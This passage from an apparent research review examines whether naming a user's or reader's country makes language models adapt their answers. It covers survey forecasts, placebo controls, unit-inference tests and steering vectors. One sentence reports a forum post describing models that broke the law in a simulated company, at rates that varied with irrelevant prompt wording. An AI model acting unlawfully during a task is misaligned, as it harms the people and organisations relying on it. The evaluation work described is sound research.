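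Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle widely discussed differences between countries better than those that require detailed knowledge of institutions. GPT-5.4 broadly reproduced the order of countries from most to least religious. But it predicted far more institutional trust in India than Indians reported, and did not predict the unusually high trust Chinese respondents expressed. It also overestimated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science. A letter based on these predictions might treat a reader's faith appropriately but be wrong about their attitude to the government.

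Jordan gained the most from forecasting with three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also gained a lot. Britain, Canada and the United States improved little with GPT-5.4 and got slightly worse with Qwen. The default answers already resembled those of wealthy Western countries, as with Finland in the earlier study, so they needed only small corrections on particular questions. Models seem to handle large, familiar contrasts better than small corrections.

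Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for one language each: Jais (Arabic), YandexGPT (Russian) and Airavata (Hindi). None forecast the local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and forecasting moved Jais's answers further from those of Arabic speakers. The three models are much smaller, however, so the comparison is weak evidence of what specialized training could do for a large model.

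Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, gave ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Naming a cultural perspective in the prompt improved alignment with that culture more than asking in its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the perspective in English. Even then, the answers remained biased towards values typical of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

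### Why another forecasting test found more useful movement

Forecasts did far better in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026). The study asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer, first for "a population of adults" and then for 40 named countries. Naming the country moved the answers by 0.39 to 0.55 on the study's version of the map, which uses smaller units than Tao and colleagues' version, and brought them 0.32 to 0.38 closer to the survey. So between 70 and 83 percent of the movement was useful, compared with 9 to 32 percent for the forecasts in Wedgwood and colleagues' study.

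The models were newer, but the method probably explains much of the difference. A model that can answer "60 percent agree" doesn't have to pick one answer for a divided country. Daryani and colleagues also compared averages on a map, where an overestimate on one question can cancel out an underestimate on another. The map's ten questions include the importance of God, which models forecast well, but none about confidence in particular institutions. The two studies are compatible if models are broadly right about a country but wrong about many details.

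*The Culture Within* (2026) gives some support to this interpretation. It compares how similarly models represent 43 countries internally with how similarly people in those countries answer surveys. Among pairs of countries in the same region and equally far apart, those with more similar values also tended to have more similar representations, so the models had learned something about cultural similarity beyond geography.

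The average error in Daryani and colleagues' study varied by country. It was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Four of the five countries with the largest errors, including Japan, were in East and Southeast Asia. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the center of the map.

Daryani and colleagues also report that the models' picture of a country is out of date by an average of 4.5 to 7 years. They estimated this by finding which of a country's past surveys best matched each model's answers. A model can't match a survey later than the latest one, so any inaccuracy can only count as a lag. Most countries had three surveys and the rest had four, so a random choice would be a little over one survey behind on average. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the longest lag, was 0.97 surveys behind. Some of the lag may therefore be ordinary error. Naming the year of the latest survey didn't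 make the answers more accurate, so a user can't fix the problem by adding a date.

### Distance and direction

Naming a country can also move a model's answers away from that country's. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models the 24 questions of Hofstede's survey, which yields scores on six dimensions such as power distance. They measured each model's distance from a country by adding up the differences between the model's scores and the country's published ones. When the prompt named France, the models' combined distance from France grew by 14 percent, and all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France.

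Luther and Brown conclude that every model shifted closer to the United States, but in their own figures DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1 were all further from it with the French prompt than without it. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large account for the entire fall in the combined distance from the United States, and Llama 3.1 alone accounts for more than half of the increased distance from France. It's more accurate to say that the prompt failed to make these models' answers French than that it made them American.

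Another reason for caution is that Hofstede's formulas include constants he did not publish. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that this rules out comparing absolute scores. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the midpoint of each dimension at 50. Different constants would shift every model's score on a dimension by the same amount, which could change which country a model is closest to.

The result for France was atypical. The same kind of prompt reduced the combined distance by 22 percent for India, 19 percent for Japan, 17 percent for China and 13 percent for the United States, while the distance for Iran rose by about 4 percent.

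*Prompt and Prejudice*, a Princeton senior thesis by Rajesh (2026), found that naming a country often brought eight models' answers closer to the human answers. But "distance reduction and directional accuracy do not always move together", so a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the answers moved in the right direction.

Measuring distance and measuring direction can lead to different conclusions about the same prompt. Suppose a model's default position on a map is three units east of a country. A prompt that moves it one unit west and one unit north reduces the distance from 3 to about 2.2, even though the move north was a mistake. A prompt that moves it seven units due west moves it in exactly the right direction but too far, leaving it four units away, farther than where it started.

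If a model's answers move in the right direction for a country but go too far, a request for moderation might help correct them, but if they move in the wrong direction, the model needs better information.

### Should answers on values depend on where the user lives?

A forecast can be right or wrong, so matching the survey more closely clearly improves it. The same is true of a persona prompt that asks for a typical Jordanian. It's less clear how a model should answer when a user only mentions living in Jordan. Wedgwood and colleagues don't take a position on this, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté don't say whether a model's answers should vary with the language of the prompt.

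The main argument for changing the answer is that the default isn't neutral. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the example of a hospital assistant that helps a family decide how much risk an aging parent should be allowed to take. The assistant's answer depends on a moral preference that the family can't see and can do little to change. If the model gives more weight to the parent's independence than people in the family's country usually do, giving the same advice everywhere applies one population's values to all the others.

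But a country is a poor guide to an individual. In the earlier example of a divided country, "agree" was the best match for the population, yet 30 percent of its people disagreed. Someone in that minority may be asking because they have fallen out with their family over the issue. An answer fitted to the Egyptian average is little help to an Egyptian who has begun to doubt their religion, and a model that knows only the user's country can't tell that the user has these doubts.

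Majority values can also conflict with other people's rights. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) found that models whose survey answers were less Western were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated human rights principles. Some models agreed, for instance, that a husband should always know where his wife is. The study compared different, now outdated models and didn't test prompts that name a country, so a country cue might not have this effect. But the finding shows why a closer match with a survey isn't automatically an improvement. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* therefore addresses how far any move towards a country should be allowed to go.

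In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI commits to a rule that adapting ChatGPT to a country may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how models should behave, also barred such adaptation in ChatGPT from overriding the document's more important principles. The rule about facts protects users in any country from an account of history slanted to suit that country. It gives less guidance on how much independence an aging parent should have, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about that. OpenAI's 2026 announcement also lists "reflecting cultural norms and values" among the things that make AI locally relevant.

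Where a user lives is a good reason to change the parts of an answer that depend on local conditions, such as the law, available care and relatives' likely reactions, but a much weaker reason to change a judgment about what is right. Users' stated values should count for more than their country's average, although models don't always treat them that way. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), models put a personal preference ahead of a cultural norm mainly when the stakes were low, when both people shared the preference, or when the preference concerned comfort, autonomy or practicality.

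GPT-5.4's response to the user cue is hard to defend on either view. The shift of 0.166 is too large if a user's country should make no difference, even allowing for the effect of language, and the gain of 0.007 is far too small if the answers should match that country's. A user can avoid the ambiguity by asking separately how most people in Jordan would see the matter and what the model would advise, then deciding how much weight to give the local opinion.

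## Control tests: whether the cultural content of the cue matters

Adding almost any sentence to a prompt can change a language model's output. If a translation changes when the prompt names a Japanese supervisor, the cause may be the words "Japanese supervisor" or just that the prompt is longer and worded differently. One control is a placebo cue, a statement with no bearing on the task, such as the reader's house number. If the house number changes the output as much as the reader's country does, the size of the change is not evidence that the model used anything it had learned about that country.

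### The first placebo test

Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, ran a control test on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Each prompt mentioned one fact about a person, either cultural (country, name, favorite food or a word for a relative) or a placebo (illness, hobby, favorite programming language, favorite planet or house number). The researchers used 30 examples of each kind of fact and worded every prompt in five ways.

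The models answered 50 multiple-choice questions from each of four test sets. Two sets were culturally sensitive, one on regional etiquette and one on inferences that Americans and Indians may draw differently. The other two, on science and everyday morality, were supposed to have the same answers everywhere. If a model used the cues sensibly, its answers would vary a lot only when a culturally sensitive question came with a cultural cue. The answers from Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied a lot in all four combinations of cue and question type, and about as much with placebo cues as with cultural ones.

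On the science questions, naming a country or a food changed as many as 15 of Llama's 50 answers. Naming India changed 7, while naming biryani, the food chosen to represent India, changed 14. Some of the reasoning was strange. When the prompt mentioned someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama judged it acceptable to pick a neighbor's prized roses because the sentence was grammatical. When the prompt mentioned Java instead, Llama objected on moral grounds.

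GPT-4 was the exception. Mukherjee and colleagues measured variation by counting how many of the five wordings produced each answer, then calculating the variance of that count across the 30 cues. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 1.25. The charts of the results run up to 2.0 for Llama and Mistral, but only up to 0.8 for GPT-4. GPT-4's answers varied mainly on the moral questions, and most of all on dilemmas that cultures might well resolve differently. In the abstract of their conference paper, the researchers accordingly limit their criticism to models that are too easily swayed by arbitrary cues.

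The cultural cues had flaws too. The kinship term for Japan, *qi*, is Mandarin for "wife", and the name for Germany, Chiara, is Italian. Such mismatches would make cultural cues behave more like placebos, although the country names don't have this problem. The variance also measures only how much responses shift, not whether their alignment improves.

### Placebos in later models

Not every later model was as steady as GPT-4. In *Principled Personas* (2025), irrelevant details such as a name or a favorite color significantly affected performance on 14 to 59 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. Llama 3.1 70B was among the models at 59 percent, so larger models aren't necessarily steadier. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that unrelated facts about the person asking tended to make factual answers less accurate. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*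 (2026) found that accuracy also fell when questions included cultural details that should not affect a diagnosis, such as a patient's symptoms starting during evening prayer at a mosque.

A control can change how a result should be interpreted. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. It changed almost as many, 14.1 percent, when the researchers only reworded one sentence, so the first figure alone does not establish gender bias. They then repeated part of an earlier study of medical advice with two Llama 3.1 models, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text.

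A control should change about as much of the prompt as the cue does, so an eight-word cue needs a control of about eight words. Otherwise the comparison is skewed, because heavier rewording changes more answers. For one of the medical decisions, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 percent when the paraphrase altered 60 percent of the text instead of 5 percent.

Asking the same question many times isn't a sufficient control either. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had a larger effect than the variation between repeated answers, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. A forum post, *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, describes the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and other models. How often the models broke the law in a simulated company depended far more on irrelevant wording, such as the company's name, than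 on variation between runs.

Yang and colleagues' test could be too strict, since a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, and some of their datasets were small. But it can detect large effects. When the models were asked whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed 87 percent of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) ran the placebo test closest to etiquette in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the politeness and offensiveness of messages. Some prompts gave the model a persona with an age, gender, race, occupation and education, while others gave it a placebo persona with a height, zodiac sign and house number. The placebos sometimes moved the ratings more than the real demographics did, but without any consistent pattern.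 Claude's politeness ratings did move further from its default as the persona's age increased, from 0.16 points on a five-point scale for ages 18 to 24 to 0.26 for those over 65. GPT-4o showed no such trend, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

### Naming the wrong country

A wrong country is a stricter control than a house number because it is the same kind of information as the right country. Luther and Brown did not set out to run this control, but their data can be used for it. The table shows how far two models' answers to Hofstede's survey were from Japan's published scores when the prompt named different countries.

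| Country in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3.1: distance from Japan | GPT-5: distance from Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 251.9 | 255.1 |
| Japan | 98.0 | 252.6 |
| India | 111.9 | 266.1 |
| China | 114.8 | 241.7 |
| Iran | 194.0 | 226.3 |
| France | 258.5 | 263.5 |
| United States | 324.9 | 277.4 |

DeepSeek was clearly responding to the content of the cue, since naming France didn't help and naming the United States moved it further from Japanese values. But naming India or China produced about nine tenths of the improvement that naming Japan did. The model therefore seems mostly to have distinguished Asian countries from Western ones, rather than to have used a detailed picture of Japanese values.

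GPT-5 hardly moved when the prompt named Japan, and came closer to Japan when the prompt named Iran. Its distance from China was also much smaller with the Iranian prompt (84.0) than with the Chinese one (181.4). Small differences in the table mean little because Hofstede's constants are unpublished.

### Unstable measures

Researchers also need a measure that stays stable when nothing relevant has changed, and surveys often fail this test. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions and varied only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answers or having the model reply with a number instead of the answer's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A country cue that moves answers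 that far may therefore have no more effect than reversing the order of the answers.

A forced choice can create a preference. GPT-4o's answers seemed to put a higher value on lives in some countries than in others when it had to favor one side, but it chose "no preference" every time that option was available.

The models' preferences also shifted with the role the prompt gave them. They judged pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example one more individualist and one more collectivist, as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. An applicant and a manager might reasonably want different things from a letter, so it is debatable whether changing the role is trivial, as Khan and colleagues call it.

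Khan and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards 15 countries. With a handwritten prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Prompts optimized with DSPy reduced this ratio to 1.94. Weak steering probably doesn't fully explain the first figure. If countries typically differ by about 0.114 on a scale of length 1, the models' answers would have been about 0.7 away from the countries' answers, while random answers would be only about 0.4 away. The models may, for example, have read the scale backwards.

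Some of this instability may be specific to multiple-choice surveys. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou also found in *Break the Checkbox* that reordering the options made answers inconsistent. However, models matched the survey populations better when they did not have to pick an option. Writing an email is closer to answering without fixed options, so the problems with surveys are a weaker objection to studies of writing.

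### Recognizing readers instead of writing for them

Free text is hard to evaluate because there are many ways to write an email, and a poor one may reflect the wording of the prompt or bad luck in sampling. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2026) avoid this problem in *To Generate or Discriminate?* by reversing the task. They describe a behavior and have the model identify the country, instead of naming a country and asking how its people would behave.

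The data came from 50 readers in India, Mexico and the United States, who had marked phrases they couldn't understand in 57 English book reviews. GPT-4o and three smaller models ranked the three countries by how likely their readers were to struggle with the marked phrases. A model scored 1 for putting the right country first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, so random guessing would average 0.61.

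Nearly all the models did better than chance on average, but they scored close to chance when shown everything a single reader had marked. They could recognize some of what is typical of a country's readers, but little about an individual reader.

The researchers also had models predict which phrases each reader would find difficult. All the models flagged "FDA", the US Food and Drug Administration, even for readers whose history suggested they knew American culture well. The models sometimes missed "home run" for readers who didn't know it well.

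For individual reviews, GPT-4o identified the country more accurately from phrases that real readers had marked than from phrases that models, including itself, had predicted. It had apparently learned more about these readers than its predictions showed. The smaller models mostly did better with the predicted phrases, perhaps because they had learned similar stereotypes.

Recognition is easier than writing, however. A model can pick the right country out of three from a single telling word, and many people can recognize a formal Japanese letter but can't write one. Success at recognition is therefore evidence that models have learned something about the reader's culture, but not that naming the reader makes them apply it. Pandey and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test.

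### Changes that noise would not predict

Defenders of short cues can reasonably reply that most of the placebo tests count how many answers change, not whether the right features of a text change in the direction etiquette predicts. In the email study, the audience-targeted prompt replaced all ten first names with surnames, although it never mentioned names. A random disturbance might alter the greeting in one email, but it would be unlikely to make the same correct change in all five.

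Even Llama's erratic answers in the first placebo test suggest that the cue's cultural content matters. They often began with a greeting that matched the country, such as "Hola!" for Argentina. The greeting was useless for a science question, but a cue with no cultural content, such as a house number, would probably not have produced it.

Predicting the direction of an effect also makes small effects easier to detect. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether biographies belonged to professors or nurses. Changing a biography's subject from male to female changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but it consistently lowered the model's preference for "professor". Counting only changed answers would have made the bias look negligible.

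This reply works only if failed predictions are counted along with successful ones. Tenzer and colleagues expected more softening phrases in the audience-targeted emails, but there were fewer. The five emails also shared one prompt, so they are not five independent tests. And the surnames cannot separate the effect of the named reader from that of the translator role.

### An experiment that would isolate the cue

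Separating these explanations requires prompts that each add one sentence to the same naive prompt.

| Added sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None | The default output |
| "The reader is a supervisor in Japan." | The audience cue |
| "The reader is a supervisor on the third floor." | Whether the country matters, or any detail would do |
| "The reader is a supervisor in Brazil." | Whether it has to be the right country |
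| "The reader is a colleague in Japan." | Whether rank matters |
| "Use a polite and respectful tone." | Whether asking for politeness is enough |
| "You are an experienced business translator." | Whether a role is enough |

A control prompt that names the wrong country should use a real one. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that models reacted to the sound of made-up countries' names. The Chinese model Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while the French model Mistral put Bretherland first. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) shuffles 30 real countries so that every profile gets a wrong one, which is a better method for larger experiments.

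Asking for a translation into Japanese already suggests a Japanese reader, so a better task for this experiment would keep the language the same while changing the culture. For example, researchers could have the model write in English to supervisors in Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands, or in Spanish to readers in Mexico and Spain.

Each sentence needs several wordings. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common ways of giving a model a persona, and *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) found that the wording of such prompts strongly influences the results. With 20 emails, five wordings and ten samples of each, every row of the table would yield 1,000 texts. A program could count names and apologies in all of them, and readers from the named culture could rate a random selection without knowing which prompt produced each text. Each reader should see only one version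 of any email.

Let *N* be the average rating with no added sentence, *R* the rating with the Japanese supervisor and *P* the rating with the supervisor on the third floor. The effect of naming the country is then

(*R* − *N*) − (*P* − *N*) = *R* − *P*

The default output cancels out, so a comparison with the naive prompt alone can't measure this effect. *R* − *N* is still the relevant difference for a user deciding whether to add the sentence.

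The difference will probably be small. If naming the country adds 0.10 points, half of what the whole audience-targeted prompt added, the experiment would need about 140 readers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. This assumes that readers vary as much as they did in the email study. The experiment would need more readers if it corrected for several comparisons or showed each reader only one version of an email.

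Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register such studies in advance. Here, that would mean listing the expected changes before generating any text. If surnames and apologies appeared only for the supervisor in Japan, and readers rated those emails highest, the named reader would be the likely cause. If a request for politeness worked just as well, users could make that request instead of naming the reader.

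## Inferring the reader's background and acting on it

The argument for short cues depends on a model having learned more about a reader's culture than it uses in its answers. A badly adapted answer doesn't prove this, because the model may lack the knowledge or may have failed to infer who the reader is. To find the cause, researchers have to test what a model infers about a reader separately from how it uses that inference.

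### Measurement units as a test

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses a dataset called CAPRI (Cultural and Pragmatic Response Inference), which contains 4,992 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation is about a picture and ends with a question such as "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US.

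Most of the conversations (3,672) end with a question about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. Countries standardize the units for these, so the questions have right answers, which questions about politeness usually don't. The researchers scored only the unit, not the number. They left out distance and room size for British users, who mix metric and imperial units.

Each conversation has six versions, which reveal different amounts about the user:

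| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No history | Only the picture and the question |
| Neutral | A conversation with vague details, such as "an online platform" |
| One hint | The conversation up to the first hint, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac |
| Two hints | The conversation up to the second hint, such as a phone number in the French format |
| Full conversation | Both hints and everything that follows them |
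| Explicit | The neutral conversation with "I am from France" added |

"I am from France" is a user cue, but the user here is also the reader, so an audience cue would name the same country.

To check that the hints were clear enough, Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in each country to take the chatbot's role. These participants chose the expected unit 91 percent of the time. This somewhat overstates how easy the task is, because the researchers excluded participants who got most of their answers wrong.

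### Inferring the country and choosing the unit

The models had two tasks: to name the user's country, and to answer the user's question. A model that adapts well would use the first task to do the second. Let *X* be the conversation, *B* a possible background and *y* an answer:

P(*y* | *X*) = Σ P(*y* | *X*, *B*) × P(*B* | *X*)

The last term is the probability the model assigns to each background, given the conversation. The term before it is the probability that the model gives a particular answer to someone with that background. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every background gives the overall probability of the answer.

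Suppose a user asks what temperature to set an oven to, and the right setting is 40 °C (104 °F). After one hint, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user being French and 0.2 to their being American. If it always uses Celsius for French users and Fahrenheit for Americans, it will answer "40 °C" with probability 0.8. A second hint might raise the probability that the user is French to 0.98, and the probability of a Celsius answer would rise with it. Adding "I am from France" could then raise each by at most 0.02.

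A model can also identify the user correctly and still choose badly. If it is 98 percent sure that the user is French but would use Celsius for only 70 percent of French users, the probability that it writes "40 °C" is about 0.69. Stating the country would barely help, because the model doesn't reliably connect France with Celsius.

Miao and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families. Most were small or medium-sized, and none was among the strongest available. Without hints, the models almost never named the right country, but they guessed the right unit 30 to 60 percent of the time. With one hint, they named the right country about 80 percent of the time, while their choice of units improved much more slowly. With two hints, the best model in each family almost always named the right country but was still less accurate on units. When the user stated the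 country, this gap narrowed for every family except Llama.

Stating the country mattered even for models that could already name it, although under the formula it should have made little difference. These models were evidently not using everything they could infer. Llama seems to have had a different problem, since it often chose the wrong unit even when told the country.

The prompt also included an explicit instruction to customize the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background". Everyday requests rarely include one, so the gap could be larger in normal use.

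The average scores are weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem. Most of the ten countries use metric units, so a program that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in about 74 percent of the conversations. A model could therefore improve its average just by using metric units more consistently. Scores for American users and for prices would be a stricter test, because always answering in metric units and dollars fails in nearly all of those cases.

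### Writing the inference down

The gap shrank when models reasoned in writing before answering, and it shrank most when they were prompted to infer the user's background first. With that prompt, the best model in each family chose the right unit about as often as it named the right country, or more often. Always using the same units would have been right 74 percent of the time, and these models did better, so they were adapting to the user.

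Small models benefited less. Miao and colleagues searched the written reasoning for an explicit step from the user's country to the unit, such as concluding that the speed should be in km/h because the user is from China. With the instruction, the largest Gemma model took this step in 93 percent of cases and the smallest in 3 percent. For the two Qwen models, the figures were 97 and 71 percent. The search relied on connecting words like "so" and "since", so it missed some reasoning that made the same link without them.

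The instruction probably works much like an explicit cue. Once a model has written that the user is from France, "France" is part of the text it is continuing, just as if the user had typed it. The model then needs only the familiar link between France and Celsius, and no longer has to infer Celsius directly from a phone number.

Reasoning can only help if the model has the relevant knowledge, which may be why it didn't help on its own in Ng and Kasneci's tests with robots. There is far more text online about which countries use Celsius than about whom people in Mexico would want a robot to help first.

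### Hints that change every answer in the same way

The other CAPRI questions have no right answers. They ask whether a clock shows morning, noon, afternoon, evening or night, or whether a basket holds "few", "some" or "most" of something. People in different countries use these words somewhat differently, so Miao and colleagues checked whether a model's answers for different countries diverged as the hints accumulated.

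They did, but Gemini's answers about clocks are less encouraging. One hint changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. The model responded to the presence of a hint, much as other models responded to placebo cues, and the particular country made little difference.

Hints can also change answers to questions where the user's background is irrelevant, so more changes here don't indicate better adaptation. Gemini described a basket of eggs as containing "some" eggs. When the user was called Lucas and mentioned samba, it answered "half", but when the user said "I am from Brazil", it still answered "some". Across all these questions, hints changed 5.6 percent of the largest Qwen model's answers, while stating the country changed 2.6 percent. The gap was smaller for Gemma, and for Gemini the effect was slightly larger for stating the country.

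### The language of the question as a hint

A question's language is also a hint about the person asking, but models often make little use of it. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages with questions about things that vary by place, such as laws and dates. The models tended to give answers that are correct for the United States, even when the question was in a language other than English. This bias was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions.

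In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual color there. The model had learned the fact but didn't use it when the language was the only hint.

To measure how common this is, the researchers wrote questions with two possible answers, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. One question asks whether the user is more likely to be named Sergey or Bill. They asked it once in Russian without naming a country, and once in English after "I live in Russia". They call the difference in accuracy the explicit–implicit localization gap. The gap was 35 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 22 for the 27-billion one. For Llama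 3.1, it was 37 points at 8 billion parameters and 20 at 70 billion.

Part of the gap may reflect reading ability rather than unused cultural knowledge. The language changed along with the cue, so a model that reads English better than Bengali would do better in the explicit condition anyway. The largest gap, 68 points, was for a small model in Bengali. The cue also tells the model the user's country, which the language leaves uncertain, since someone who writes in French may live in Montreal. When it wasn't told the country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the questions about the user's city, which seems sensible.

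Putting a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question closed much of the gap. Hints worked less well in CAPRI, probably because they were less directly connected to the answer. A French phone number isn't directly associated with Celsius, whereas "borscht" and "Sergey" are both strongly associated with Russia, and the only other option was American.

Explicit context also made open-ended writing less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 prompts, such as a request for a short story about a boy and his kite, collected 30 answers to each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Stating the country raised average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma model, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. Some loss of variety is expected, because stories set in one country have more in common than stories that could be set anywhere. GPT-4o, used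 as a judge, also rated the explicit versions as more stereotypical.

### Adding the country without a prompt

If a model already has the knowledge, it should be possible to bring it out without adding anything to the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues tried this with the smaller Gemma model by changing its activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text as it passes through the model's layers. They recorded the activations for questions with a statement such as "I live in Turkey" and for the same questions without it. Subtracting one average from the other gives a steering vector:

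*v* = average activation with the country − average activation without it

While the model answered a question that named no country, they added this vector to its activations at one layer, multiplied by a number that set its strength. The table gives the percentage of answers that fitted the local culture, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Questions about | No country | Vector added | Country stated |
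|---|---|---|---|
| The user's city | 43 | 80 | 100 |
| The user's name | 61 | 74 | 91 |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 56 | 61 | 79 |
| Cultural knowledge from an existing test | 75 | 77 | 86 |

The vector helped a lot with cities and names but only slightly with the broader questions, and it never worked as well as stating the country. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers reported results for the layer and strength that worked best. Still, a vector calculated only from questions about names raised the score on cities from 43 to 67 percent. That vector can't have supplied the names of Turkish cities, so the model must already have learned them.

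A vector could also have produced these scores by steering the model away from the American option, so Veselovsky and colleagues repeated the test with five options, each from a different country. The Turkish vector raised the score from 29 to 53 percent, compared with 84 percent when the prompt named Turkey. The French vector raised it only from 23 to 31 percent, compared with 86 percent when the prompt named France.

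In sample answers, the vectors sometimes steered the model to the right region but the wrong country. When asked for a traditional dance, the model with the Turkish vector described the dabke, which comes from Lebanon, Syria and their neighbors. With the Bangladeshi vector, it chose a classical dance from southern India. DeepSeek's survey answers had a similar weakness with Asian countries.

In another experiment, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another to find where cultural information affects the answer. The middle-to-late layers, roughly 23 to 30, mattered most, whether the prompt stated the country or only hinted at it through its language. Both cues may therefore work through the same part of the model, though the language had a weaker effect.

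Two later studies support the view that models contain cultural knowledge that prompts don't fully bring out. Both used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into many features. *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that removing certain cultural features made models worse at tasks that depend on culture. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that steering improved results even when the prompt already contained cultural information, although the benefit varied between cultures.

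### What happens inside a model when a prompt names a country

*The Culture Within* tested how well models give advice about everyday situations in 75 countries. In one of its 9,261 scenarios, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model has to advise the host. Adding "This interaction takes place in Indonesia" should lead the model to recommend opening the present later.

The researchers compared each model's activations just before it began to answer, with and without the country named in the prompt. Naming some countries changed the activations much more than naming others, and advice for those countries also tended to improve more, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.65 in the three models tested. Naming the United States caused the smallest change, which suggests that the models' default is close to how they represent that country.

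This helps explain why a cue improves advice more for some countries than for others, but it doesn't show that the change in activations causes the improvement. The correlation is also between country averages, so it can't predict whether a cue will improve a particular email.

Even with an explicit cue, a model leaves much of its knowledge unused. The next table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the models chose or wrote advice that fitted the local norm.

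| Model | Wrote it, no country | Wrote it, country named | Chose it from two options, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 58.2 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4 | 63.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 51.9 | 74.5 | 87.3 |

Choosing an answer is easier than writing advice, since guessing scores 50 percent. But the written advice often failed because it was unfocused rather than wrong. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks but left out family, which comes first in the documented norm. When the prompt also mentioned the value behind the norm, Gemma made visiting family the top priority. A cue can therefore work better if it includes what matters to the reader as well as where they live.

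Models can also contradict norms that they have just applied correctly. Llama correctly identified declining a second helping as polite in Sweden, but when the prompt stated the opposite, it presented the false norm as the Swedish custom. When prompts stated false norms like this one, only 16 to 43 percent of the models' written advice matched the real norm.

The researchers then blocked the models from drawing on the false sentence while answering. In scenarios the models had handled correctly when given only the country, this raised the share of correct advice from 26 to 89 percent in Llama and from 18 to 86 percent in Gemma. The false norm had overridden the models' knowledge without erasing it. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the models' processing directly.

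Someone who half remembers a rule of etiquette may therefore get better advice by saying they aren't sure of it. When the user expressed doubt about the false norm, the share of correct advice rose to between 43 and 91 percent, depending on the model. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, the share was below 8 percent for all three models.

### What an explicit cue adds to a hint

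The explicit statements in these experiments described where the user was from, where the user lived or where a scene took place, so none of them was a true audience cue. The experiments are still good evidence that models often have cultural knowledge they don't apply, and that naming a country leads them to use more of it. With an explicit cue, the model doesn't have to infer the country from names and phone numbers, which avoids the risks of guessing someone's identity from them.

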